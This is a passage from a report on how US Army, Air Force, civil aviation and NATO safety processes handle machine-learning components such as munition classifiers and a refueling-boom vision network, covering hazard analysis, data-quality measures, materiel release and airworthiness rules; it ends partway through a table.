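They did not apply the analysis to a real training set. Their example comes from CV-HAZOP, an existing catalogue of computer vision hazards with 1,469 entries. Analyses of this type usually consider one failure at a time, but a classifier may work in snow or at dusk and still fail when it snows at dusk. Checking every pair of entries in the catalogue would mean considering more than a million combinations. The method also leaves the choice of statistical checks to the developer and sets no pass mark. These gaps are understandable because the method was offered to the safety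 community for discussion, but a review board could not use it as a rule.

The department soon began teaching the method. DeLuca and Rupert spoke at a DAU web event on AI system safety, where topics included the objectives of the first AI course and hazard analysis for machine learning data sets. Green concluded from the August talks that older analyses would have to address data: the preliminary hazard analysis would have to include an early look at the data, and the functional hazard analysis would have to justify acquiring them. This would bring safety engineers into a program before it had paid for its data, when changes are cheapest.

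### A contractor's process

Some contractors wrote their own procedures in the meantime. *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, by Devoid and Middendorf, described the procedure used at A-P-T Research, an engineering company in Huntsville, Alabama. They presented the paper at XPONENTIAL 2024, an uncrewed vehicle industry conference, rather than through the System Safety Society.

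They treat AI safety as a specialized part of software safety, which is part of system safety. Engineers first define where the system will operate and secure a supply of data. A level-of-rigor analysis then determines how thoroughly they must examine the component. To find hazards, they analyze how the component affects the rest of the system, whether the training data cover its operating conditions, where the data came from, and whether the model suits the problem.

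Devoid and Middendorf call the next step a module performance assessment. AI specialists estimate how often the component will be wrong, and software safety engineers work out whether a wrong answer could contribute to a mishap. The team then improves the data or adds guardrails, which are usually software limits on the component's output. It tests the changes and goes back to look for new hazards. Any remaining risk goes to the system safety program for acceptance, so the authority to accept risk stays where MIL-STD-882E puts it.

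The division of labor is the most useful part, because a statistician may know the error rate but not how a wrong answer affects the fins, while a safety engineer may understand the effect but not know the error rate. Devoid and Middendorf are also rightly cautious about using a measured success rate as a probability, since a slight change in operating conditions can alter the rate considerably.

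The guardrails are less convincing for a classifier. Devoid and Middendorf want them to block outputs that break set limits or differ from the "ground truth", the known correct answer. Like the munition's position check, a limit on where an aircraft may release its payload does not correct a wrong label, and the aircraft has no ground truth for the label unless another sensor supplies it. The paper also has no worked example and does not explain how to choose the level of rigor, a step the joint guidance presumably covers.

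The two practitioner papers disagree on a basic point, the cause of underfitting, in which a model fails to capture the pattern in its data. Devoid and Middendorf attribute it to a network with too few layers and nodes, while Carter and colleagues call it a sign of too little training data. The first explanation is closer to normal usage, since a small training set more often leads to overfitting, in which a model memorizes its examples. A reviewer who relied on the second could tell a contractor to collect thousands more pictures when the remedy was a larger network.

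## How Army release and aviation safety offices adapted their reviews

A contractor that has finished its own safety work on a trained component still needs the customer to accept the equipment. The Army does this through materiel release, in which officials certify that an item is safe, suitable and supportable before units receive it. An item is suitable if it meets its requirements and works reliably on its mission, and supportable if the Army can maintain it and train people to use it. Army Regulation 770-3, dated July 2021, set the procedure until a new policy replaced it in 2026.

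Two Army offices tried to fit trained software into this process. Engineers at the Armaments Center at Picatinny Arsenal, New Jersey, which develops conventional weapons and ammunition, looked for ways to measure data and models. The safety office of the Aviation and Missile Command (AMCOM), which handles safety certification for the command's equipment, concentrated on the hazard analysis.

### The safety documents

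Schumeg (2022), in *Armaments Center Analysis of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Impacts*, listed 15 kinds of safety document for materiel release. The central ones are the safety certification and its supporting data package, a safety confirmation from the Army Evaluation Center, and either a system safety risk assessment or a signed acceptance of the mishap risk. Most of the others concern physical dangers. Reviewers of a munition would look for its surface danger zone, the area people must stay out of during firing, and for certificates from the boards that examine fuzes, ignition systems and explosives. An aircraft needs an airworthiness release. Software has a quality statement and a supportability statement, but Schumeg lists neither under safety.

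No document on the list specifically covers training data. A careful program would include an analysis of its training images in the safety data package, but a reviewer checking the package against the list would not notice if that analysis were missing.

### The Armaments Center's plan

Hilburn (2021), in *Army Software Suitability Statement Criteria for AI*, adapted the checks that the center's quality engineers make before they sign off on software. For ordinary software, they review the specifications, test the program and require that no Priority 1 or 2 defects remain. For a trained model, Hilburn wanted them to certify the data and test the model on data withheld from training. If the system keeps learning, an engineer should watch the developers lock it before the final tests, so that the Army tests and releases the same version.

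Hilburn defined a failure as an incorrect response and kept the rule against serious defects. Every real classifier gives some incorrect responses, so the rule is of little use until someone decides which ones are serious. Hilburn left the detailed criteria and the process for certifying data to later work. He also described ordinary difficulties of the job, including developers who see quality engineers as "the bad guys" and some projects that leave few documents to review.

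Schumeg presented a wider plan at a Nuclear Regulatory Commission conference in March 2022. He wanted to adapt the level of rigor to the way developers build AI, define levels of autonomy and an AI criticality index, and find ways to evaluate data sets for "risk and readiness". The Air Force drafters had left a similar index unfinished a year earlier, and Schumeg did not give a scale for his.

*Application of Traditional Materiel Release Process to DoD Ethical Principles of AI* (Werner, 2023) describes how the center then turned its concerns into a roadmap of just over 100 initiatives. Engineers asked the offices involved in release what they needed, narrowed the sources of risk to 12 critical causes, and made a card for each initiative listing its prerequisites, possible partners and next steps. The paper also argues that the existing release documents already support the department's ethical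 principles for AI. Test reports and reliability statements, for example, would reveal a biased system, but only if the tests included the conditions in which the bias appears. A program that overlooked snow when collecting training images may overlook it in testing too.

Schumeg and Werner reported in *Summary of DEVCOM AC Work on Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (October 2023) that the center had taken part in a level-of-rigor workshop, helped write an Army white paper on AI safety requirements, and was leading a working group on AI risk with the Army Test and Evaluation Command. The criticality index and the adapted tasks had not yet been established. Schumeg and Werner also wanted each data set to be complete and certified before anyone trained a model on it, which would make programs justify their data early. But developers often discover a gap in the data only when a trained model fails,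 so certifiers would probably have to approve the same data set several times.

### A score that weighs mistakes

The center hired two teams for six months to work on measures for safety-critical machine learning. AriAcoustics and a university partner focused on data cards and model cards, which are standard summaries of a data set or a model. OptTek Systems, an optimization company in Colorado, and the University of Alabama in Huntsville worked on numerical measures. *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models* (Werner, Schumeg et al., January 2024) called the results reasonable approaches. Its authors include the officials who commissioned the work and the researchers who did it, so that assessment is not independent.

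One proposal was a safety score, which adjusts a classifier's accuracy for the cost of its mistakes. A yes-or-no classifier can be right or wrong in two ways each. Experts estimate the cost of all four outcomes and divide each cost by the total to get its weight. A simple version of the score would be:

safety score = weighted correct answers ÷ weighted answers of all kinds

Suppose two versions of the munition's classifier each examine 1,000 pictures, half of them showing tanks, and each makes 20 mistakes. Version A misses 18 tanks and mistakes 2 other vehicles for tanks. Version B misses 2 tanks and mistakes 18 other vehicles for tanks. Both are 98 percent accurate. If a correct answer has a weight of 1, a missed tank 2, and another vehicle mistaken for a tank 20, version A scores 0.93 and version B scores 0.73.

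Werner and colleagues suggest basing the weights on the risk criteria in MIL-STD-882E to avoid relying on expert opinion. The criteria can't do this for harm to people, because the standard's severity categories only rank those outcomes. They place a death above a lost work day but give no ratio between them. Raising the weight of a wrongly chosen vehicle from 20 to 200 would lower the scores to 0.69 and 0.21 with no change in either classifier. The score also depends on the mix of test pictures, so it is useful for comparing two versions on the same test with the same weights but would make a poor pass mark. Werner and colleagues do not propose a minimum score.

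### Six measures of a data set

The team also took six measures of data quality, each scored from 0 to 1, from earlier academic research. The last column lists hypothetical faults in the munition's training set.

| Measure | What it captures | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent representation | Whether one thing always has one name | Some labels read "ambulance" and others "medical truck" |
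| Completeness | How many values are present | A third of the records lack an infrared reading |
| Feature accuracy | How close the inputs are to their true values | A badly calibrated camera |
| Target accuracy | How close the labels are to the truth | Ambulances labeled as trucks |
| Uniqueness | The share of samples that are not duplicates | The same frame copied hundreds of times |
| Target class balance | The relative number of samples in each class | 10,000 tanks and 50 ambulances |

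These checks would catch clerical errors, such as wrong labels, that Nagy's alignment test could miss. But a data set with no examples of snow could still score perfectly on all six, because "completeness" here measures blanks in the records, not missing kinds of weather. Werner and colleagues leave that problem to a separate analysis of operating conditions.

The paper also proposes damaging the data on purpose. Engineers might delete infrared readings until completeness falls to 0.9, then measure how much worse the model performs. A program could use the result to decide how reliable its sensors must be, which is more useful than a quality score alone. The paper describes the procedure but gives no figures from a trial.

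### Searching for failures

For trained models, the researchers wrote software that looks for the smallest input change that changes a classifier's answer. A classifier is fragile if a small change is enough. They demonstrated the software on a model that classifies foliage cover in wilderness areas. They also adapted the measure to pairs of classes that would be dangerous to confuse, which for the munition could be ambulances and tanks. Werner and colleagues do not report the scores.

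Falsification, a search for inputs that make a model break a safety rule, produced more concrete results. The researchers tried it on an open-source neural network that steers a simulated car behind another car. One search found several situations in which the network would turn when it should go straight, but none could arise within the simulation's feasible operating conditions. Another search varied the lead car's movements to bring the two cars as close together as possible and found several patterns that ended in a collision. A final search found movements that led the following car off the road.

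A review board could use findings like these because each one is a specific failure that engineers can replay and try to fix. However, the searches do not measure how often a lead car would move in those ways, so an official could not convert the findings into a mishap probability. A failure may also exist even if a search finds none. None of the published trials used data from a weapon.

The center paid for a second phase. Federal Compass' *STTR Phase II Award for Verification, Validation, Assurance, and Trust* records a $1.2 million contract that began in June 2024 and was due to end in June 2026. The contractor was Optimization Technologies, which Inknowvation's *Concurrent Kriging for Modeling and Simulation Analysis* lists as another name for OptTek.

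Jon Vigil of OptTek described later work at a September 2025 workshop that the Armaments Center co-sponsored. His team had added adaptive sampling, which uses the results so far to choose where to test next, and used it to map the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior (Systems Engineering Research Center, 2025). The examples were a driving simulator, collision-avoidance systems and adaptive control models. The team was still extending the methods to image-based models, the kind a munition's seeker would use. The workshop report gives no failure counts for the examples. Its summary recommends stress testing for AI in general, but the organizers wrote that summary partly with Google's Gemini, so it is hardly a statement of Army policy.

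In March 2026 the center was still asking industry how to certify that a data set is complete. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (2026) reported that the center also wanted a new acceptance standard for AI systems in which nobody can trace a requirement through the source code to a function. Companies may submit ideas until March 2031. Four years after Schumeg's plan, the center evidently considered both problems unsolved.

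DefenseScoop's *Army moves to assess AI’s ‘unpredictable behaviors’ and safeguard autonomous systems* (2026) described a different approach that the Army was also paying for, under a prototype contract worth up to $6.3 million. The software would chart how a system's inputs lead to actions and events, then produce an AI "risk profile".

### The aviation safety office's method

*Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes the AMCOM safety office's approach. Mutuel wrote that current safety requirements were "likely not adapted to AI-enabled systems". Her judgment deserves more weight than a similar complaint from a researcher because her office has to apply those requirements.

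Mutuel defines AI broadly to include statistical methods, machine learning, deep neural networks and expert systems that reason from stored knowledge. She ranks systems by how much they decide. At level 1 the software assists a person, and at level 2 people and software work as a team. At level 3A the software decides but a person can override it, and at 3B nobody can override it. The office expected requests for materiel release of systems up to level 3A. The guided munition would be at 3B, outside that range, if nothing could stop it after launch. A radio link that let an operator abort the attack would bring it down to 3A.

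Army practice has treated the risk built into equipment separately from the risk of using it on a particular operation. Mutuel wants to assess them together, as "composite risk", because the safety of a trained function depends heavily on where and how a unit uses it. Under the method, the assessment would also continue after release, with the units that receive the system monitoring it and reporting problems.

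She also adds system theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that treats accidents as control problems. Engineers using STPA look for orders or actions that would be dangerous in a particular situation, whether or not anything has broken. Traditional analyses mostly cover the effects of failed parts, but a classifier that labels a bus as a missile launcher may be working exactly as its developers built it.

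As for evidence, Mutuel identifies seven concerns over the life of a trained function. They amount to questions that a program would have to answer:

- Which data matter to safety, and what hazards could they introduce?
- Does the training cover the situations that matter to safety?
- What limits apply to pruning, the removal of parts of a network to make it smaller?
- Are the training and testing models independent of each other?
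- Is the validation comprehensive?
- How does the system stay within its intended operating conditions?
- How do reports from the field lead to changes?

The question about pruning is a good addition because a developer may shrink a network to fit a small onboard computer after most of the safety work is done. But Mutuel sets no minimum for any of these.

### A scouting drone

Mutuel's example uses launched effects, the Army's name for small drones that a helicopter or another platform releases to scout ahead or attack. Her slides include a list of stakeholders and a simplified analysis. The following mission is hypothetical but follows her four steps. A trained function in the drone searches for enemy missile launchers and recommends targets to a helicopter crew, who decide whether to fire.

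Engineers first identify who has a stake in the mission and what each group could lose. Mutuel's list includes commanders, aircrews, remote operators, maintainers, ground scouts, noncombatants and pilot instructors, but not the enemy. For noncombatants, the loss is death or injury, and the hazard is that the crew mistakes a civilian bus for a launcher.

The engineers then draw the lines of control. A command post gives the crew its mission, the crew directs the drone, and the drone sends back pictures and labels. Scouts on the ground report to the command post. In the third step, the engineers consider four ways each order or action could be unsafe.

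| How an action can be unsafe | In this mission |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The crew does not call off the attack when a bus drives into the area |
| Somebody takes it | The crew fires at a bus that the drone labeled as a launcher |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The crew fires before the scouts have confirmed the target |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The drone stops tracking the launcher before the missile arrives |

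Finally, the engineers work out why each action might happen. The crew might fire at a bus because the training pictures contained no buses of that type. Or the scouts might know it is a bus but have no link that carries their report to the crew in time. No part has failed in the second case, and a better classifier would not remove the danger unless it made no mistakes. The engineers could require a direct link from the scouts, then test whether a warning reaches the crew before it fires.

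Mutuel reports that the office found missing interfaces when it applied the analysis to the Army's future helicopters and the systems around them, and that the work also produced test cases covering several disciplines. The result is encouraging but hard to judge, because she does not report how many interfaces were missing or whether an ordinary hazard analysis would have found them too.

The drone's software would still need a criticality index and a level of rigor. STPA does not supply the missing tasks for a trained function or estimate how often the classifier is wrong. Mutuel calls this type of analysis an avenue, "but not a complete solution". The analysis needs an experienced team that includes operators, maintainers and trainers, and she warns that the Army is losing institutional knowledge.

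### Measuring the part or analyzing the mission

The Armaments Center's measures apply to the trained component, while the AMCOM analysis covers the people and equipment around it. The two would work well together because the mission analysis could identify the most dangerous mistakes, and engineers could then give those mistakes the largest weights in the safety score and search for inputs that cause them. Neither Mutuel nor Werner and colleagues describe such a combination.

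A program that can do only the mission analysis or the measurements would do better to choose the mission analysis if a crew makes the final decision, because many of the dangers will depend on what the crew knows and when. The classifier's own errors and the measurements matter much more for a munition that nobody can recall.

Neither approach is known to have become Army regulation. The Armaments Center's request to industry is strong evidence that its measures had not become an Army standard by March 2026. Mutuel reported that AMCOM had begun updating its Regulation 385-17, on software system safety, to cover AI. It is uncertain whether the command has issued that update, which would be a command regulation, not an Army-wide one. She also listed AI and machine learning among the subjects for revision F of MIL-STD-882.

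The summary of changes in the Department of the Army's general safety regulation, *The Army Safety and Occupational Health Program* (2023), covers subjects from electrical safety to infectious agents but not AI. It is unclear whether the Army Combat Readiness Center, the service's safety center, has issued separate guidance on machine learning.

### A new release process

The Army changed its materiel release policy in 2026. *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* (McCallum, 2026) describes a policy that applies to all Army programs and gives the release decision to portfolio acquisition executives, the officials responsible for delivering whole groups of systems. McCallum presents this as giving authority to the officials who are accountable. The official under pressure to deliver a system therefore also decides whether it is ready.

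Programs now pick the requirements that apply from a library, instead of starting with a long list and asking to remove some. Early in development, they also sign agreements with safety, test and other specialists about what evidence the release decision will need. A safety engineer could use such an agreement to require a hazard analysis of the training data years before release, without waiting for an Army-wide rule. But if nobody asks for that analysis, there is no fixed checklist to require it.

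The Army piloted the process for six months in 26 programs, including a control group. McCallum reports less paperwork and faster decisions but gives no safety results, and six months would be too short to show a change in mishaps. Launched Effects took part and delivered its drones more than eight months sooner, but McCallum does not say whether they contain trained functions.

Gaydon and Barrett (2026) wrote in *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* that when the Army Test and Evaluation Command clears equipment for soldiers to try, it now tells commanders what the hazards are, how to reduce them and what risk remains, instead of treating safety as a "binary gate." The command has also merged the Army Evaluation Center, which supplied the safety confirmation on Schumeg's list, into a new organization.

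This suits trained software in one respect, because a commander who knows that a classifier is unreliable in snow can avoid using it there. But testers can only warn about conditions that someone has examined. The Army still has to rewrite Regulation 770-3 to match the new policy, and it plans to produce a playbook for programs. It could use either document to require evidence about training data, though McCallum mentions no plan to do so.

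## The Air Force's airworthiness advisory and safety rules

Before an aircraft flies, its military service must find it airworthy. In its airworthiness policy, the U.S. Air Force (2025) defines this as a particular configuration's ability to get into the air, stay there and complete the flight safely within approved limits. Giving a trained network new weights arguably creates a new configuration, even if the airframe and code are unchanged. A delegated official decides whether a modification affects airworthiness, and if it does, the program must continue through the U.S. Air Force process.

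The criteria come from MIL-HDBK-516C, a Department of Defense handbook published in December 2014. Edition D came out in May 2026. Program engineers select the criteria that apply to their aircraft and adapt them where necessary, which they call tailoring. For each criterion, they also set a standard and a method of compliance, which is how they will show that the aircraft meets the standard. The selected criteria, standards and methods of compliance make up the certification basis.

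The U.S. Air Force explains methods of compliance in an older bulletin with the example of people who have to get over a bar. Measuring their clearance is a test, watching them clear it is a demonstration, and accepting proof that they have done it before is similarity. Similarity works well for a fuel pump that has flown on another aircraft, but it is much weaker for a trained function because a new camera or different weather can change the function's answers.

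Engineers then write a compliance report with the evidence, the findings, and the hazards and risks associated with any criterion the aircraft does not meet. Under an older U.S. Air Force bulletin, the program prepares a system safety risk assessment for each unmet criterion. An official must then decide whether to accept the risk, as with an unfinished software task under MIL-STD-882E.

Section 15 of the handbook covers computer systems and software, so a trained function is most likely to have difficulty meeting the criteria in this section. A separate Air Force circular from March 2017 describes what engineers have to verify for some of these criteria.

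### A two-page advisory

The U.S. Air Force's two-page Airworthiness Advisory AA-22-02, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), applies to every aircraft that the Air Force, its Reserve or the Air National Guard owns, leases, operates, designs or modifies.

A "complex function" is software that has no pre-programmed behaviors and outcomes and instead reaches its solutions through training and adaptive, learning algorithms. The examples are neural networks, machine learning, artificial intelligence and "similar non-deterministic algorithms". Because the list names neural networks, a contractor would struggle to argue that a network with fixed weights is exempt, though it might make that argument under PSP-9 in the unmanned systems guide. The definition is otherwise loose. The Navy team's scoring test would cover a regression line fitted to flight data,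 but it is unclear whether the Air Force would call that a complex function.

Conventional flight software has a finite set of states, fixed data and control paths, and expected outcomes. The Air Force warns that tests and analyses designed for such software may not be enough to verify complex functions, and that such functions typically fail to meet all of the Section 15 expectations.

The Air Force does not list the criteria that machine learning systems fail to meet. Programs must identify them from an attachment to the 2017 circular, which sets out the attributes the Air Force expects of software and its development process. Other sections of the handbook may need tailoring too. The Air Force also names no evidence, such as results on withheld test data or a review of the training set, that would make up for an unmet criterion. Its only design guidance is that a program may have to develop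 "specific architectures" when a complex function supports a safety-critical one.

The advisory has little formal force. Its stated purpose is to tell program offices what the Air Force expects, and it recommends only that they talk to the airworthiness office's specialists early in development. Ignoring it would still be unwise, because Jacqueline Janning-Lask signed it as the service's Technical Airworthiness Authority, the position that approves a certification basis or delegates the approval. A program that arrived late with a neural network and an untailored Section 15 would be seeking approval from the same office whose advice it had ignored.

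The Air Force had good reason to keep the advisory short in 2022. It had no accepted method to cite, and the AI criticality index in its 2021 draft standard had no tasks assigned to it. Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library*, a consultancy's collection of current documents with entries up to June 2025, still includes the advisory. The Air Force applied the advisory to all versions of the handbook, so it presumably applies to edition D unless the new Section 15 has incorporated it.

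### A network that guides a refueling boom

In *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, Capdevila Llompart (2023) argued that military aviation lagged behind civil aviation in updating its rules for machine learning. Her case study, a visual guidance system for air-to-air refueling, is also a good test of the advisory.

In a hypothetical version, a tanker trails a rigid boom 15 meters long. A network finds the fuel receptacle on the receiving aircraft in camera pictures, and conventional software steers the boom toward it by changing its pitch and yaw. If the network's estimate is wrong by an angle e, the tip of the boom misses by about

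miss = 15 meters × tan(e)

A one-degree error puts the nozzle 26 centimeters from the receptacle, perhaps against the canopy. The advisory applies because the network supports a safety-critical function, keeping the boom from striking the other aircraft.

The program office would take the design to the airworthiness specialists before the contractor had settled how the network connects to the boom controls. They would then sort the Section 15 criteria. The boom controller and the program that runs the network are ordinary code, so engineers can hold them to the criteria as written. The weights cannot satisfy any criterion that depends on outcomes defined in advance. For those criteria, the program office could propose another method of compliance, such as measuring the miss distance on withheld video of many aircraft types in different lighting.

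The program would also need an architecture that tolerates errors by the network. A laser rangefinder could check the network's estimate of distance, and a simple monitor could stop the boom if the two disagreed or if the boom moved too fast near the other aircraft. The monitor would work much like the deterministic checkpoint in the unmanned systems guide. An operator could also retract the boom by hand.

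A rangefinder can confirm that a surface is two meters ahead, but not that the surface is the receptacle. So the network's accuracy still matters, but the Air Force gives no target for it. Because the same office advises every program, its specialists can at least keep their answers consistent, though a contractor bidding on a new tanker may have no way to learn what the specialists accepted on the previous one.

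### The civil standard

The AI working group of the National Airworthiness Council, a US body concerned with certifying aircraft, held summits in 2021 and 2022 and ran a survey. It was also following a civil project that might supply the missing methods. SAE International and EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, had formed a joint committee on AI in 2019.

The committee began with a statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), or AIR6988, which reviewed existing standards to establish how and why engineers cannot rely on them for AI. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) meeting that August, gives the main reasons, which are that people can neither directly understand a trained design nor trace it to the function's purpose. The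 Navy team made the same diagnosis in the same months.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes another problem, related to Mutuel's question about pruning. Developers train a network on powerful computers, then convert it to run on a small one in the aircraft, and slight differences between the two can change its behavior. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to show that the conversion has done no harm. For the boom, this would mean testing the network on the tanker's own computer.

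EASA also wants developers to put a number on how well a network will handle inputs it has not seen. One textbook method gives a limit on how far the true error rate can exceed the rate measured on n independent test pictures, with 95 percent confidence:

margin = √(3 ÷ 2n)

With 10,000 pictures, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, which is far too wide for a boom that could kill a pilot. The limit also holds only for conditions like those of the test, as with any measured error rate.

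SAE calls the committee's planned standard ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It treats one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run as a single unit, called a machine learning constituent. For the boom, the unit would include the software that crops and brightens each picture before it reaches the network. Developers derive requirements for performance and data quality from the needs of the whole system, and they must provide more evidence when a failure would be more serious.

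The standard's first issue covers only models that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Civil aviation engineers assign design assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. They cannot use the standard if the hazard analysis puts the trained part above level C. EASA has set the same limit on the first applications it will accept.

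The boom network would probably be at level A or B. An independent monitor might justify a lower level, but as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, EASA gives no reduction merely because the trained part belongs to a larger system. The civil standard would therefore be least useful for the functions that most concern the Air Force. The ceiling is still a sensible rule. It requires a civil engineer to find another design when nobody knows how to verify a critical network. MIL-STD-882E has no such ceiling, and a military program can ask an official to accept a High risk instead.

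### Late, but moving

Publication of the standard has been delayed repeatedly. In mid-2025, EUROCAE aimed to publish it by the end of that year. SAE's first ballot had closed in April with about 1,800 comments to answer. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced a wider consultation, which began on August 1. By then, the SAE International and EUROCAE committee planned to hold a second ballot in March 2026 and publish in June.

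In April 2026, EUROCAE's *Broadcast 24* (2026) reported that members had worked through the formal objections and gave a new target of July to September. In late October, the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, now due on December 31, 2026. A companion report on use cases is due in June 2027, so developers will probably have the standard some months before the examples.

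Regulators have not finished their rules for AI either. EASA cited the draft in its first proposed rules, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments on those rules closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

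The FAA has proceeded case by case. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes, replacing an algorithm that needed far more computing. The pilot can disregard the advice, so the function is only at level D. Collins sent the FAA a paper on the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. The two then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper, as it usually does to settle new certification questions.

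The Air Force advises programs to approach it early, which leads to a similar negotiation. However, Collins deliberately chose an easy function, so little can be inferred about the boom from its success. The Air Force does not have to accept the civil standard, but a program could already propose parts of the civil approach, such as the check on conversion, as methods of compliance in its own certification basis.

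### The general safety rules

Air Force programs are also subject to DAFI 91-202, the service's general instruction on preventing mishaps, which the Air Force Safety Center is responsible for. It is unclear whether the instruction mentions machine learning. The May 2026 supplement for the Arnold test complex does not mention it, even though the Department of the Air Force rewrote the supplement's software rules in some detail.

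Arnold has three levels of rigor for software that affects safety:

| Arnold's level | Criticality index in MIL-STD-882E | Analysis required, besides safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 and 2 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Medium | 3 | Requirements and architecture |
| Low | 4 | None |

Because Arnold combines the top two levels, the interlock on the guided munition would no longer take code analysis off the classifier's list.

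Two other rules would help with a trained function. Engineers must not omit a hazard just because they cannot quantify it, and for software and control systems they should consider STPA, the method that the Army's aviation safety office adopted. Arnold's checklist of typical hazards is less useful, because under control systems it lists power outages, moisture and "sneak software" but nothing about data. Trained functions may be rare in a test complex's own equipment, so the omission is weak evidence about the Air Force as a whole.

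### Rating what the pilot had to do

Arnold limits the credit a program can claim for a human safeguard. Robert Joslin, a retired Marine Corps test pilot who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, has proposed a way to record what the human did. He noted in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) that test pilots have scales for rating workload and an aircraft's tendency to oscillate under their control, but none designed for aircraft with AI.

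His Pilot Intervention Rating Scale is for test flights. In a talk published as SETP's *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, he defined an intervention as acting against a threat in order to maintain safety margins, such as by interrupting an automated task. After each intervention, the evaluator answers a few yes-or-no questions to reach a rating from 1 to 6.

| Condition | What the intervention avoided | Existing procedure | Improvised procedure |
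|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Inconvenience | 1 | 2 |
| Abnormal | Minor damage or minor injury | 3 | 4 |
| Emergency | Major damage, serious injury or death | 5 | 6 |

If the boom drifts toward the canopy and the receiving pilot drops away using the standard emergency separation, the event counts as a 5. If the pilot had to invent a maneuver, it would be a 6, and the program would need to write a procedure as well as fix the network. Joslin also wants someone to check whether each intervention was warranted, because a pilot who breaks off for no reason can reduce the safety margin.

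The scale would give a program a consistent record of its close calls, which the advisory does not require. Pilots can't use it to record errors they don't notice, which may be the most dangerous ones. Its top level also combines death and serious injury, which MIL-STD-882E can place in different severity categories. Joslin suggests that extra flights could give the AI more chances to learn. But if developers retrain the network on those flights, the earlier ratings will describe only the version before retraining.

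Joslin also found that the regulations, guidance and policies for testing AI systems lack standard terms, and often lack the terms altogether. For example, the FAA and the U.S. Air Force use "deterministic" differently. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine, the FAA uses "learned AI" for fixed, deterministic algorithms and "learning AI" for those that keep changing in service. The Air Force groups neural networks with non-deterministic algorithms. The FAA would therefore classify the boom network, whose weights are fixed, as deterministic, while the Air Force would classify it as non-deterministic. A contractor that works for both could easily write a requirement that one of them misreads.

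## NATO's munition software publication and the British alternative

Besides the US joint handbook, MIL-STD-882E refers engineers to NATO's AOP-52 for help analyzing software. The current version, *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (Edition B), took effect in November 2016 and replaced a 2009 edition. It applies to all types of weapons and related systems, so it covers a munition whose seeker uses machine learning.

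NATO's CNAD (Conference of National Armaments Directors) Ammunition Safety Group, where member nations agree on rules for safe munitions, approved Edition B. The nations record their agreement to use it in STANAG 4452, a six-page companion document. NATO says the agreement is meant to provide reasonable assurance that munition software will behave with an acceptable level of risk.

NATO calls AOP-52 a reference document, "not a compliance document", and does not intend it to override national standards. But it has a long chapter of design requirements, most worded with "shall" or "must". Buyers and suppliers normally start from the whole list, remove what does not apply, and make the rest binding on the developer through the contract.

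### American and British roots

NATO took many of Edition B's definitions from American military standards, and its software control categories closely resemble those in MIL-STD-882E. The American and NATO documents refer to each other, but to old versions. MIL-STD-882E came out in 2012, so it can only refer to the 2009 edition of AOP-52. The latest version that Edition B lists is MIL-STD-882D, which the Department of Defense had replaced four years before Edition B came out. It is unclear which edition US safety offices cite today.

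Two of Edition B's main ideas are British. A program must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", and it must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. MIL-STD-882E lets an official accept the risk of unfinished code analysis, but a program presenting a safety case has to explain why the remaining evidence is good enough. For a trained function, giving that explanation is harder than accepting the risk.

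The two documents also rate the munition's classifier differently. Under the American rules, an interlock can complete the classifier's command, which helps move the classifier into control category 3. Edition B's matching category for commands requires a human to complete them. A supplier could instead argue that the classifier only generates information for a safety decision, which also falls into category 3, but there would still need to be several independent safeguards against each hazard. If the argument fails, the classifier stays at index 1.

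Even if it succeeds, much of the code work remains.

| Criticality index | Minimum code analysis in MIL-STD-882E | Code tasks in AOP-52 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of code | Walkthrough, independent review, safety analysis, and review of critical functions |
| 2 | None | Walkthrough, safety analysis of the most important modules, and review of critical functions |
| 3 | None | Review of critical functions |
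| 4 | None | None |

Every cell in the catastrophic column of NATO's AOP-52 matrix is 3 or lower, so software tied to a catastrophic mishap always gets some code review. AOP-52 is therefore the stricter document for ordinary software. For a trained function, however, the extra code review it requires is the kind of work that gives reviewers the least information.

### What NATO assumed about software

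None of Edition B's six chapters mentions neural networks or machine learning. An annex describes eight ways to develop software, but training it on data is not one of them. Yet the opening overview describes people leaving the control loop because software can make accurate decisions "without emotion or doubt".

NATO states that software has no random behavior. A routine either always fails or never fails on a given combination of inputs. This describes a classifier with fixed weights better than the American guidance does. NATO's one reference to "non-deterministic actions" concerns the hardware and supporting software around a program, which can make the program behave unpredictably.

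NATO infers from this that software has no failure rate in the usual sense, and adds that there is no accepted method for measuring one. This reasoning works for a fuze timer, because engineers can correct the faulty line of code once they find it. It works less well for a classifier, whose errors can be counted but not corrected one by one. Edition B is also inconsistent on this point, since it calls elsewhere for quantitative evidence in the safety case.

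### Five requirements applied to the classifier

The table takes five of Edition B's general requirements and guidelines and applies them to the munition's classifier.

| Requirement | Can the classifier meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
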